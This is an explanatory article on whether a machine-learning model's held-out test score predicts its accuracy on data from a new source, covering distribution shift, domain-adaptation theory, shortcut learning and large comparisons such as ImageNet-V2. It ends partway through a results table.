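# Does performance on a held-out test set predict how an AI system performs on data from a new source?

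## What a held-out test measures, and how new data can differ

Most current AI systems learn a task from examples. To build a program that finds malaria parasites, for instance, developers collect thousands of photographs of blood cells, label each one as infected or uninfected, and let the program adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A program can achieve this by memorising the photographs, so developers keep some others back and measure the share of these that the finished program labels correctly. This is a held-out test, and research papers and leaderboards usually report its result. A clinic in another country, with its own microscope and its own way of staining blood, needs to know how often the program will be right on that clinic's cells. The held-out test alone cannot show whether that rate will be close to the test result.

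### Training, validation and test data

In practice, developers divide their examples into three parts. They use the training set to fit the parameters of the model, which is the trained program. They use the validation set, which some medical authors call the tuning set, to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set unused until training has ended so that it can measure performance on data the model has never seen, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

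*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together are enough to give a test score a statistical guarantee. The test examples must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, which assigns odds to every combination of input and label. And there must be enough of them. The average error on the test set then estimates the expected error, which is the model's average error over endlessly many further draws from the same distribution.

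Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The standard error of that 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 88% to 92%. With 10,000 images, the margin would shrink to about 0.6 points. But the margin covers only the uncertainty from which images happened to be in the test set. Adding more images of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty about the model's accuracy on images from a new source.

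The margin of error can be too narrow even when the test data come from the same source as the training data, because real examples tend to come in related groups. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a small malaria detector on 3,320 to 4,719 cells at a time, all from 30 groups of blood slides. Treating every cell as independent gave a margin of ±0.6 points. Resampling whole slides instead gave ±1.2 points on two of the three random splits and ±3.3 on the third. In the worst case, several thousand cells gave about as precise an estimate as 150 independent cells would.

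One test set can be used to evaluate many models. If *k* models are chosen without looking at the *n* test examples, all their performance estimates are accurate to within an error on the order of √(log *k* / *n*), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Estimates for a hundred models are therefore not much less precise than estimates for ten. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that repeatedly choosing the best model by its test score weakens this guarantee. However carefully developers protect the test set, a small test error guarantees performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution as the training set, as Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021).

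### How one source differs from another

A source is the process that produced a body of data, such as one hospital, microscope, laboratory, website or benchmark (a public dataset with a fixed test). Each source has its own way of collecting and labelling data. A held-out test gives a same-source score, which machine-learning papers call in-distribution (ID) performance. The new-source score, which they call out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, is the score on data from a source absent from training. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. How much harm a shift does, and whether anyone can repair it, depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

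The simplest way new data can differ is in the inputs. Hospitals stain tissue by different protocols and photograph it with different scanners, so the same tumour can appear in a different shade of purple. Miller and colleagues used such a dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, whose new-source slides come from a hospital that supplied no training slides. Castro and colleagues describe a model for outlining brain tumours that is trained on sharp research scans from 3-tesla machines, mostly of older patients, and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. They call the change of equipment acquisition shift and the change of patients population shift. Population shift alone is fairly harmless. It doesn't change the relationship between image and label, so a good predictor remains good, provided that the training data covered the kinds of patient who appear later.

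Class frequencies can change too. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported pneumonia in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). How a study recruits patients can also shift the frequencies within a single hospital. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial chest X-ray system at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria (*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*). They could include only patients who had also had a CT scan, and they caution that this group may contain more disease than ordinary X-ray patients do.

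A change in how common each class is can have a large practical effect, even if the model recognises each class as well as before. On unseen slides from its home source, Hou and colleagues' detector recognised 93.9% of infected cells and 97.4% of healthy ones. Half the cells in their test set were infected, so a positive result there would be right about 97% of the time. If only 1% of cells were infected, a positive result would be right 27% of the time, and at 0.5% it would be right 15% of the time. Developers can correct for this shift by reweighting the model's training to match the new frequencies, provided that infected cells still look the way they did and someone knows those frequencies from, say, an epidemiological survey.

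Such arithmetic does not help when the relation between input and label changes in some other way, so that the same readings mean something different. This may have happened in hospitals in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses reported too many. Signs that had pointed to bacterial sepsis could now come from a new virus. However, Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards, so some of the extra alerts may well have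 been correct.

Finally, people at two sources can look at the same image and label it differently. Pachitariu and Stringer (2022), in *Cellpose 2.0*, wanted to pool three collections of microscope images in which annotators had outlined individual cells, but the collections followed different conventions. Annotators of the Cellpose collection skipped any nucleus without a visible cell body around it, while those of TissueNet always outlined it. Cellpose outlines ran towards the outside of the cell, but some TissueNet outlines stayed close to the nucleus. Pachitariu and Stringer say that none of these styles is a mistake. A model that has learned one style will lose points when scored against another, even if it finds every cell. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for such annotation shift other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image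 Analysis* (2026) classes changed diagnostic criteria as concept shift, which it ranks as the most severe form of shift.

### Level, ranking and gain

"Does the score carry over?" bundles together three questions with different answers. The level is the score itself, the ranking is the order of the models, and the gain is the improvement of one model over another. An invented example, in percent correct:

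| | Home source | New source 1 | New source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 78 | 60 |
| Model B | 90 | 76 | 81 |
| Model C | 85 | 70 | 74 |
| Gain of A over B | +2 | +2 | −21 |
| Gain of B over C | +5 | +6 | +7 |

On new source 1, every model loses 14 or 15 points. A hospital that expected 92% would be badly misled, but one that only wanted the best of the three models would still have chosen correctly. On new source 2, the held-out test predicts neither the models' scores nor their ranking, and A, which ranked first on the held-out test, comes last. B beats C on the held-out test and both new sources, so a researcher who claimed only that B improves on C would be right in each case.

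Real results can resemble new source 1. ImageNet is a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept the same order. Miller and colleagues found that when many models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on the original test set, the points often fall close to a straight line. The size of the gains from one model to another is less stable than the order. When experts relabelled ImageNet pictures and allowed several correct labels per picture, the differences between models shrank, although rankings on the benchmark are largely consistent across scoring rules.

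### The ladder of tests

A developer can make the test data more or less foreign to the model. From the easiest test to the hardest, the usual steps are these:

1. Random split. The developer shuffles all examples and sets some aside, so images of the same patient can land on both sides.
2. Split by patient or slide. Everything from one patient or slide goes to the same side. The score then estimates performance on new patients from the same source.
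3. Leave-one-source-out. The developer trains on all sources but one, tests on that one, and repeats until each has had its turn. This is the repeated form of a cross-source holdout test, in which every example from one or more sources stays out of training and serves only for testing.
4. Fully external data. The developer freezes the model and runs it on data that other people collected and that played no part in its development. Medicine calls this external validation.

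The last two steps differ because whoever assembles a multi-source dataset tends to select, clean and label all of it in the same way, and outside data has not been handled that way. A review of AI in breast cancer pathology, *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, recommends patient-level splits, site-level validation and, above all, testing the locked model on independent cohorts, preferably from a later period.

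The size of the drop at each step varies widely. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, compared the first two steps on optical coherence tomography, which images a volume of tissue as a stack of thin slices. Neighbouring slices look almost alike, so a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set. When they kept all slices from the same patient or volume on the same side of the split, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.5% on breast tissue and from 89.9% to 60.3% on one collection of retina scans. The retina collection covers only 45 people, and its scores varied by about 8 points from one split to the next, but that is much less than the 30-point drop.

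Hou and colleagues found that the same detector scored 97.1% with a random split of cells and 95.6% with whole slides kept apart. The gap is within the variation between their training runs, so their case rests on all eight models they tried scoring lower with slides kept apart. The gains from design choices shrank more than the overall score. Each of four choices seemed to add between 0.4 and 0.8 points under the random split, but between −0.1 and +0.2 under the slide split, which is indistinguishable from zero.

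Hou and colleagues had training data from only one source, so they could not leave sources out in turn and instead tested the detector on external data. On cells from a European laboratory, infected with the same parasite species, it scored 79.5%, a drop of 16 points. Part of that drop may come from how Hou and colleagues themselves cut the healthy cells out of larger images. On a dataset with a different malaria species, different staining and different scanners, the detector scored 53.2%, below the 55% that a program would get by calling every cell healthy.

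### Validity and the boundary of the task

Psychologists and educational testers use "validity" to mean the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a test score. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account in which validity belongs to the inference, not the test, so the same 90% score can be strong evidence about next month's patients at the same hospital and weak evidence about patients at a hospital in another country. They separate generalization (from the test examples to further draws from the same source), extrapolation (to other datasets) and conceptualization (to the task itself), and each inference needs its own supporting conditions. Other papers divide validity differently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) discusses predictive validity, which is whether the score predicts performance in real use, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World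 Benchmark* (2021) discusses construct validity, which is how well a benchmark represents a task. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks lack evidence of construct validity and are largely useless as a result. That seems too sweeping when a benchmark still supports a narrower conclusion, as ImageNet does about the ranking of models.

The LessWrong post *the true test dataset for a generalised task* proposes a rule for choosing test data. Textbook practice is to draw the test set from the same distribution as the training set, which the post accepts when the task is only to process more data of the same sort. For a broader task, it argues that the test set should be as far as possible from the training data while still falling within the task. Its example is a model that describes how a program will run. If developers train and test it on Python code, it could score highly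 even if it can handle only a certain style of Python. Success on Java would rule that out. A distant test set therefore guards against overfitting to the training distribution as well as to the training sample. The post adds that such a test set is good for about one use, because repeated tuning turns it into another validation set.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Java is only one of many programming languages, and a system that passes on Java may still fail on Haskell. A failure on Java also matters little to a company that writes only Python. The importance of a result therefore depends on what counts as "inside the task", which, according to the post, is whatever the programmer wants it to be. It is hard to see what else could settle this, because the training examples fit many tasks equally well. Every infected cell in Hou and colleagues' training data carries the same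 species of parasite, so the cells are examples of "find this species in thin blood smears" and equally of "find malaria". The 53.2% on the other species is irrelevant to the first task but a failure at the second. Labelling conventions call for the same kind of decision. How wide an annotator draws a cell's outline is outside the task for someone counting cells but central to it for someone measuring their area.

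## What theory can promise about new sources

Any guarantee about a new source has to rest on an assumption about how that source relates to the old one. One long-standing approach assumes that the two probability distributions are close. If D is the distribution at the home source and D′ the one at the new source, Miller and colleagues write the general form of such a guarantee as

|acc(D) − acc(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′)

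where acc is a model's accuracy and d is a distance between distributions. One possible distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. "The model answers correctly" is such an event. So if no event is more than 3 percentage points likelier at one hospital than at the other, a model that scores 92% at home must score between 89% and 95% at the new hospital.

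### Bounds based on distance

Total variation is rarely usable. It counts every difference, including ones that have nothing to do with the task: a hospital's name printed in the corner of each scan would be enough to push the distance to its maximum. It is also impossible to estimate accurately from a finite sample unless one already knows something about the distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoided both problems by counting only differences that matter to a chosen class of models. For a task with two possible labels, their bound for every model in the class is

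error at the new source ≤ error at home + ½d + λ

The held-out test gives the error at home. The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree at home and how often they disagree at the new source. Estimating it takes no labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two sources that any single model in the class can achieve. If annotators at the two sources follow conflicting conventions, no model can satisfy both, and λ is large. Calculating λ requires labels from the new source, so users of the bound generally assume that it is small.

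In practice, developers can approximate d by training a second classifier to tell home images from new ones. If the best such classifier is wrong on a fraction *e* of an even mixture of the two, ½d is roughly 1 − 2*e*. Suppose that a tumour detector has an error of 5% at home, that λ is 2%, and that the second classifier identifies the hospital correctly 90% of the time because the stains differ. The bound on the detector's error at the new hospital is then 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.87, so its accuracy there could be anything from 13% to 100%. If the second classifier were right 97% of the time, the bound would exceed 1 and rule nothing out. The bound guarantees better accuracy than the 50% expected from a coin toss only when the hospitals' images are similar enough that the second classifier is right less than 71.5% of the time.

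These figures also leave out a term for estimating d from a finite sample. It grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and d is estimated from 100,000 unlabelled images per source, this term alone is about 2 at 95% confidence, while the largest possible error is 1.

When a bound is loose, the assumptions allow for the model doing badly, but they don't imply that it will. As Miller and colleagues point out, bounds of this type can show that the new-source score is highly predictable only where it nearly equals the same-source score. They can't capture a consistent drop, such as every model losing about 14 points. A wide bound also doesn't determine how models will rank, because their scores can fall in any order within it.

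### What no algorithm can do

Many algorithms that learn from unlabelled images from the new source assume covariate shift, which means that some inputs become more or less common but any given input keeps the same label probabilities. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even with such images, this assumption cannot replace either a small d or a small λ.

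Their simplest example can be pictured as points on a ruler. The home examples all lie on odd marks and have the label 0, while the new examples all lie on even marks and have the label 1. Each allowed model cuts the ruler at one place and gives each side its own label. When the marks are finely spaced, such models can hardly separate the two sets of points, so d is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no mark occurs in both sources and so none changes its label. Yet the model that is perfect at home is wrong on almost every new example. Two sources of photographs will likewise almost never contain exactly the same image, so the data can't contradict the assumption that identical images would have identical labels.

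The general proof uses two possible new sources with the same inputs and opposite labels. An algorithm that has labelled home data and unlabelled new data receives the same information in both cases, so it produces the same model. That model's error rates on the two sources add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% on at least one of them. Using this idea, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues showed that under covariate shift, neither a small λ alone nor a small d alone is enough for a guarantee. The earlier bound shows that the two together are enough. But knowing that λ is small requires some knowledge of the labels at the new source, which no number of unlabelled images can provide.

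The result matters for a popular family of methods that convert images into an internal description in which the two sources look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the error at the original source and the remaining distance between the sources are both small, but the error at the new source is still large. This can happen when the conversion matches the wrong things, such as one hospital's tumours with the other's healthy tissue. These methods can therefore worsen performance when their assumptions fail.

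### Importance weighting

When a new source contains familiar kinds of input in different proportions, developers can correct the held-out score by importance weighting. They weight each test example by how common that kind of input is at the new source relative to the original source.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 test X-rays come from fixed machines, where a model is right 95% of the time, and 200 from portable machines, where it is right 70% of the time. The held-out score is 90%. At a new hospital, portable machines take 80% of the images. Each fixed-machine image therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each portable one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted score is 75%, which is what the model will score at the new hospital if only the mix of machines differs.

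Weighting depends on several conditions. Both sources must label by the same rule, a condition that Mohri lists in lecture slides on domain adaptation. Every kind of input that can occur at the new source must also be possible at the home source, which Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe as a common strengthening of covariate shift. If the new hospital uses a third type of machine that the home hospital doesn't own, no weighting can make up for the missing images. Developers also need to know the weights, or have enough unlabelled data to estimate them. They need a large test set too, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. In the X-ray example, the 1,000 weighted images give an estimate about as precise as 308 ordinary ones would. When the conditions hold, weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the new-source score, but *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*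 (2022) describes the assumptions behind such estimates as strict and untestable.

Developers can use the same weights in training, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two cases to show how much the result then depends on the labelling rule. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a model predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. In the home source, the correct label is 1, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The new source contains only numbers above 0.95. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.85, which gives a 5% error rate on the home source. Weighted training counts only errors on numbers above 0.95, so it moves the cut-off to 1. If the new source labels its numbers 1, as the home source does, the weighted model is always right there and the ordinary model is always wrong. If the new source labels them 0, the results are reversed. A developer without labels from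 the new source would see identical data in both cases.

### Why accuracies might fall on a line

Distance bounds cannot explain the pattern described earlier, in which many models lose accuracy on new data but their scores stay close to a line. Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model that can produce it.

There are two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and each input is a list of *d* numbers (*d* here has nothing to do with the distance above). The average input is μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, and random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every number. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by its weights θ, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. Its accuracy depends on how large the average total is compared with the noise in it:

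acc(D) = Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖)

‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The inverse of Φ, called the probit transform, turns an accuracy back into a signal-to-noise ratio. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

The new source changes the class mean to μ′ = αμ + βΔ and the noise to σ′ = γσ. So α rescales the old signal, γ rescales the noise, and β says how far the mean also moves in a random direction Δ. Putting these into the formula for accuracy gives

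Φ⁻¹(acc(D′)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc(D)) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ)

The cosine measures how closely the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. If that direction is random, the cosine is usually around 1/√*d*, which is close to zero when inputs have many dimensions. In that case, the theorem shows that the last term is at most (β/γσ)√(2 log(2/δ)/*d*) with probability at least 1 − δ. Without that term, the equation describes a straight line through zero with slope α/γ.

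With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the line gives these results:

| Accuracy at home | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Accuracy at the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.036 | 0.726 | 76.6% |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% |

Every model's accuracy falls at the new source, but the ranking stays the same. Gains on the test set carry over, though their size changes. Raising test accuracy from 85% to 95% adds 10.9 points at the new source, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds 7.3. When Miller and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 dimensions, linear classifiers followed the line, as did some nonlinear ones that the theorem does not cover.

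After testing a few older models at the new source, a developer could use such a line to predict a new model's score there. But the developer can't know the slope before that testing, because α and γ describe the new source. The line also depends on three assumptions.

The direction of the shift must be independent of the model. Suppose β = 0.5 and σ = 1, and two classifiers both score 95% on the original source, but one has a cosine of +0.6 with the shift and the other −0.6. They would score about 93% and 80% on the new source. An adversary who knew the models could choose a shift that produces such a gap. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from other data, can break independence in a helpful way, because the model may score above the line if that data contains information about the shift.

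The theorem predicts accuracy on a new source precisely only when the number of dimensions is large. With the same β and σ and 100 dimensions, its 95% range for a model that scores 95% on the original source is 84.5% to 90.1%. With 100,000 dimensions, the range is 87.5% plus or minus 0.1 points.

Finally, the noise can grow, but it must keep its shape. Suppose one classifier uses a faint signal in a very quiet measurement (average 0.1645, noise 0.1) and another uses a strong signal in a noisy measurement (average 1.645, noise 1). Both score 95%. If a new camera adds noise of 0.5 to each measurement, the first drops to about 63% and the second only to about 93%. If the camera instead multiplied all the existing noise by the same factor, the two classifiers would still have equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues found support for this prediction in an experiment with noisy photographs.

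The Gaussian model is best read as proof that a line can arise from simple causes. Miller and colleagues did not intend it to describe real photographs, and a hospital cannot use it to determine in advance whether its own data will meet the three assumptions.

### Models that fail on the same examples

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the linear trend without assuming bell curves. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right and wrong. For each pair of models, they measured the share of images that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of pairs.

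Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test set, and each model gets right every image that a weaker one does. The images then fall into four groups. All three models get 60% of the images right, only the better two get the next 10%, only the best gets another 10%, and all three get the last 20% wrong. A new source makes some groups larger and others smaller. If the two 10% groups change in the same proportion, the models' new scores plotted against their original scores still fall on a straight line. If the first of those groups grows to 40%, the second vanishes, and the group all three get right shrinks to 50%, the models score 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle one is 20 points above the line through the other two.

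So the two sources must also be similar in a limited sense. For any three models, each pattern in which some are right and others wrong must be about equally common at both sources. Between ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, no pattern became more than 31% rarer or 38% more common, apart from a margin of less than one percentage point. Mania and Sra show that a shift of this size would not guarantee a line if models made their mistakes independently. Three such models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the original data could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% on the new data, which would put the middle model last and 16.3 points off the line. If stronger models got right everything that weaker ones did, the middle model could be at most 5.5 points off. Allowing exceptions on up to 5% of images raises this limit to about 8.4 points.

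This account helps explain why models often keep their ranking on data from a new source. A model that is correct on nearly every input that another model gets right can fall behind it only if the rare exceptions become common. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) contains a simpler version of the idea, in which models' accuracies on two test sets fall on a line because the sets mix the same easy and hard images in different proportions.

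As a forecasting tool, though, Mania and Sra's explanation has the same weakness as the Gaussian model, since checking the patterns of right and wrong answers requires labels from the new source. They also leave open why models are so similar, and whether the cause is their training data or their design. They name one model that did unusually well on the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from many sources. They guess that its mistakes differ from those of the earlier models.

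### When the better score transfers worse

When models can use a shortcut, the one that scores higher on the held-out test set can score lower on data from a new source. For example, a task might have two equally common labels and two clues. The stable clue indicates the correct label 80% of the time at every source. The shortcut does so 90% of the time at the original source and 10% of the time at other sources. Within each label, the two clues err independently.

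| Model | Home | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stable clue | 80% | 80% |
| Follows each clue on a random half of inputs | 85% | 45% |
| Follows the shortcut | 90% | 10% |

These models also lie exactly on a line, but it slopes downwards. Each point gained on the held-out test comes with a loss of seven points on data from the new source, so choosing the model with the best held-out score would mean choosing the worst one for the new source.

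Using both clues doesn't help. They disagree in 26% of home cases, and the shortcut is right in about 69% of those disagreements (18% of all home cases). The most accurate rule at home is therefore to follow the shortcut whenever the clues conflict, which is the same as ignoring the stable clue. An algorithm that minimises error on home data will learn this rule, and the held-out test results will show no sign of a problem.

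A shortcut can add information when the stable clue is imperfect, but Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that models can learn a shortcut even when they don't need one. They sorted handwritten digits into two groups and added a "background colour" that tended to match the group. The digits alone were enough to separate the groups perfectly, yet the more closely colour matched group in training, the worse a linear classifier did once the researchers reversed the colours. They trace this to the geometric and statistical skews that a shortcut creates in training data, and show that the linear classifiers they studied ignore the shortcut when both skews are absent.

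Training on several sources helps only if the shortcut works better in some sources than in others. If it works equally well in all of them, nothing in the data reveals that it is unstable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of coloured digits, includes one source where the usual link between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) found that standard methods trained on the other sources did well on those and badly on the reversed one. Adding another source with the usual colours left a large gap between performance on the worst source and the typical one, while adding a source with reversed colours made the gap much smaller.

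### How strong a shift must be to reveal a shortcut

A test on a new source doesn't necessarily expose a shortcut either. In the two-clue example, suppose the shortcut is right 85% of the time at the new source instead of 10%. The shortcut has become less reliable, but the model that follows it is still more accurate than the stable model, 85% to 80%. A developer would see accuracy on the line and wrongly conclude that following the shortcut works better on new sources. The stable model does better only when the shortcut's accuracy drops below 80%.

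In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a shift can reliably test whether a model depends on shortcuts. An earlier workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gives the central condition, which is that at the new source the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse or its signal must become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. Where the conditions hold, same-source and new-source accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore call a benchmark with such a correlation "misspecified" as a test of shortcut use.

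Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. It looked for the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis, which often appears in these images. The model could pass an external test at a second hospital whose X-rays also come mostly from treated patients, but it would miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in systems that answer questions about a text. Some test sets from new sources measured dependence on known shortcuts less well than an ordinary same-source test did, partly because the old and new data shared those shortcuts.

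Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That is good advice for testing whether a training method removes shortcuts, but a hospital choosing between finished models can use a strong line as evidence about which to buy if its data resemble the benchmark's new source. A strong line rules out the theorem's conditions, but a missing line doesn't establish them, since a change in the shape of the noise can destroy a line with no shortcut involved. A line across a whole test set can also hide exceptions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets, sometimes more than half of the new-source data, on which models that scored higher on the original source did worse.

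## Comparisons of many models on old and new data

Theory shows how accuracies could fall on a line but not how often they do. To find out, researchers run many models on two test sets, one from the same source as the training data and one from a new source. They plot each model as a point, with its original score on the horizontal axis and its new score on the vertical axis. If scores carried over unchanged, every point would lie on the diagonal. If the points form a rising line below the diagonal, models score lower on the new data but keep their ranking, and the slope is how much the new score rises for each point gained on the original test. If they form a shapeless cloud, the original score is a poor predictor of the new one. The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in new scores that the fitted line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

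### Rebuilt test sets

The mildest change of source is a new test set built to match the original one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. They drew new images from the original pools, followed the original labelling instructions and, for ImageNet, hired annotators on the original crowdwork platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The new sets are CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images, and ImageNet-V2, with 10,000.

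Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, equal to about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The models' ranking hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, a famous early network, stayed in 64th.

Gains on the old test seemed to be larger on the new one. In percentage points, the fitted line had a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, so an extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues infer that more accurate models are also more robust, but that inference depends on the scale used for accuracy. The last column below shows the difference in their accuracies after a probit transform, which stretches the crowded region near 100%.

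| Model | Original test | New test | Loss in points | Loss in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, a wide residual network | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, top-ranked model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

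On this scale, the best and worst CIFAR-10 models lose the same amount. Recht and colleagues offer a simple picture in which that would happen. Each image has a difficulty and each model a skill *s*, and a model is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

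Making every image harder by the same amount raises μ, which lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of probit units. The steep slope on CIFAR-10 may therefore arise almost entirely because the same probit change is fewer percentage points near 100%.

### Why accuracy fell

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Recht and colleagues found that later models gained at least as much on the new images as on the old ones, which is evidence against the most obvious explanation, overfitting to the test set. Researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years. If some of their progress had been specific to those images, later models, which came after more tuning, should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule out a form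 of overfitting that affects every model about equally.

They favour another explanation, that the new images are slightly harder. They recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who picked it as an example of its class, and then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on ImageNet-V2, which matched the original's selection frequencies. It fell by only 3.2 points on a version limited to images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and rose by 2.1 points on a version made of the most frequently selected images. All the images had correct labels, but the choice among them changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks when AlexNet and models of similar accuracy are excluded.

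*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how much it confuses models, and attributes much of the accuracy drop on new datasets to their larger share of confusing images.

This is puzzling because ImageNet-V2 was supposed to match the original in selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the mismatch to noise in the measured selection frequencies, which were based on only about ten annotators per image. Suppose someone flips many ordinary coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time. Their records match those of coins that always land heads, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip. Similarly, the candidate images for ImageNet-V2 had lower selection frequencies on average than ImageNet's, so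 those that matched on ten votes often had true selection frequencies below their measured ones.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 new annotators each, the original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. In the first measurement, the new images had scored slightly higher. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. Their result supports the idea that the new images were harder and explains why. It also means that most of the drop came from how people picked the images, so the drop is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose on data from a real new source. This dispute does not affect the ranking of the models.

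### Thousands of models

A line between a test set and its imitation might be a special case. Miller and colleagues therefore trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations on many kinds of new data. Their models ranged from nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, to large neural networks. These are some of the fits, on probit axes:

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
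|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet photographs with the same ten labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects on new textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
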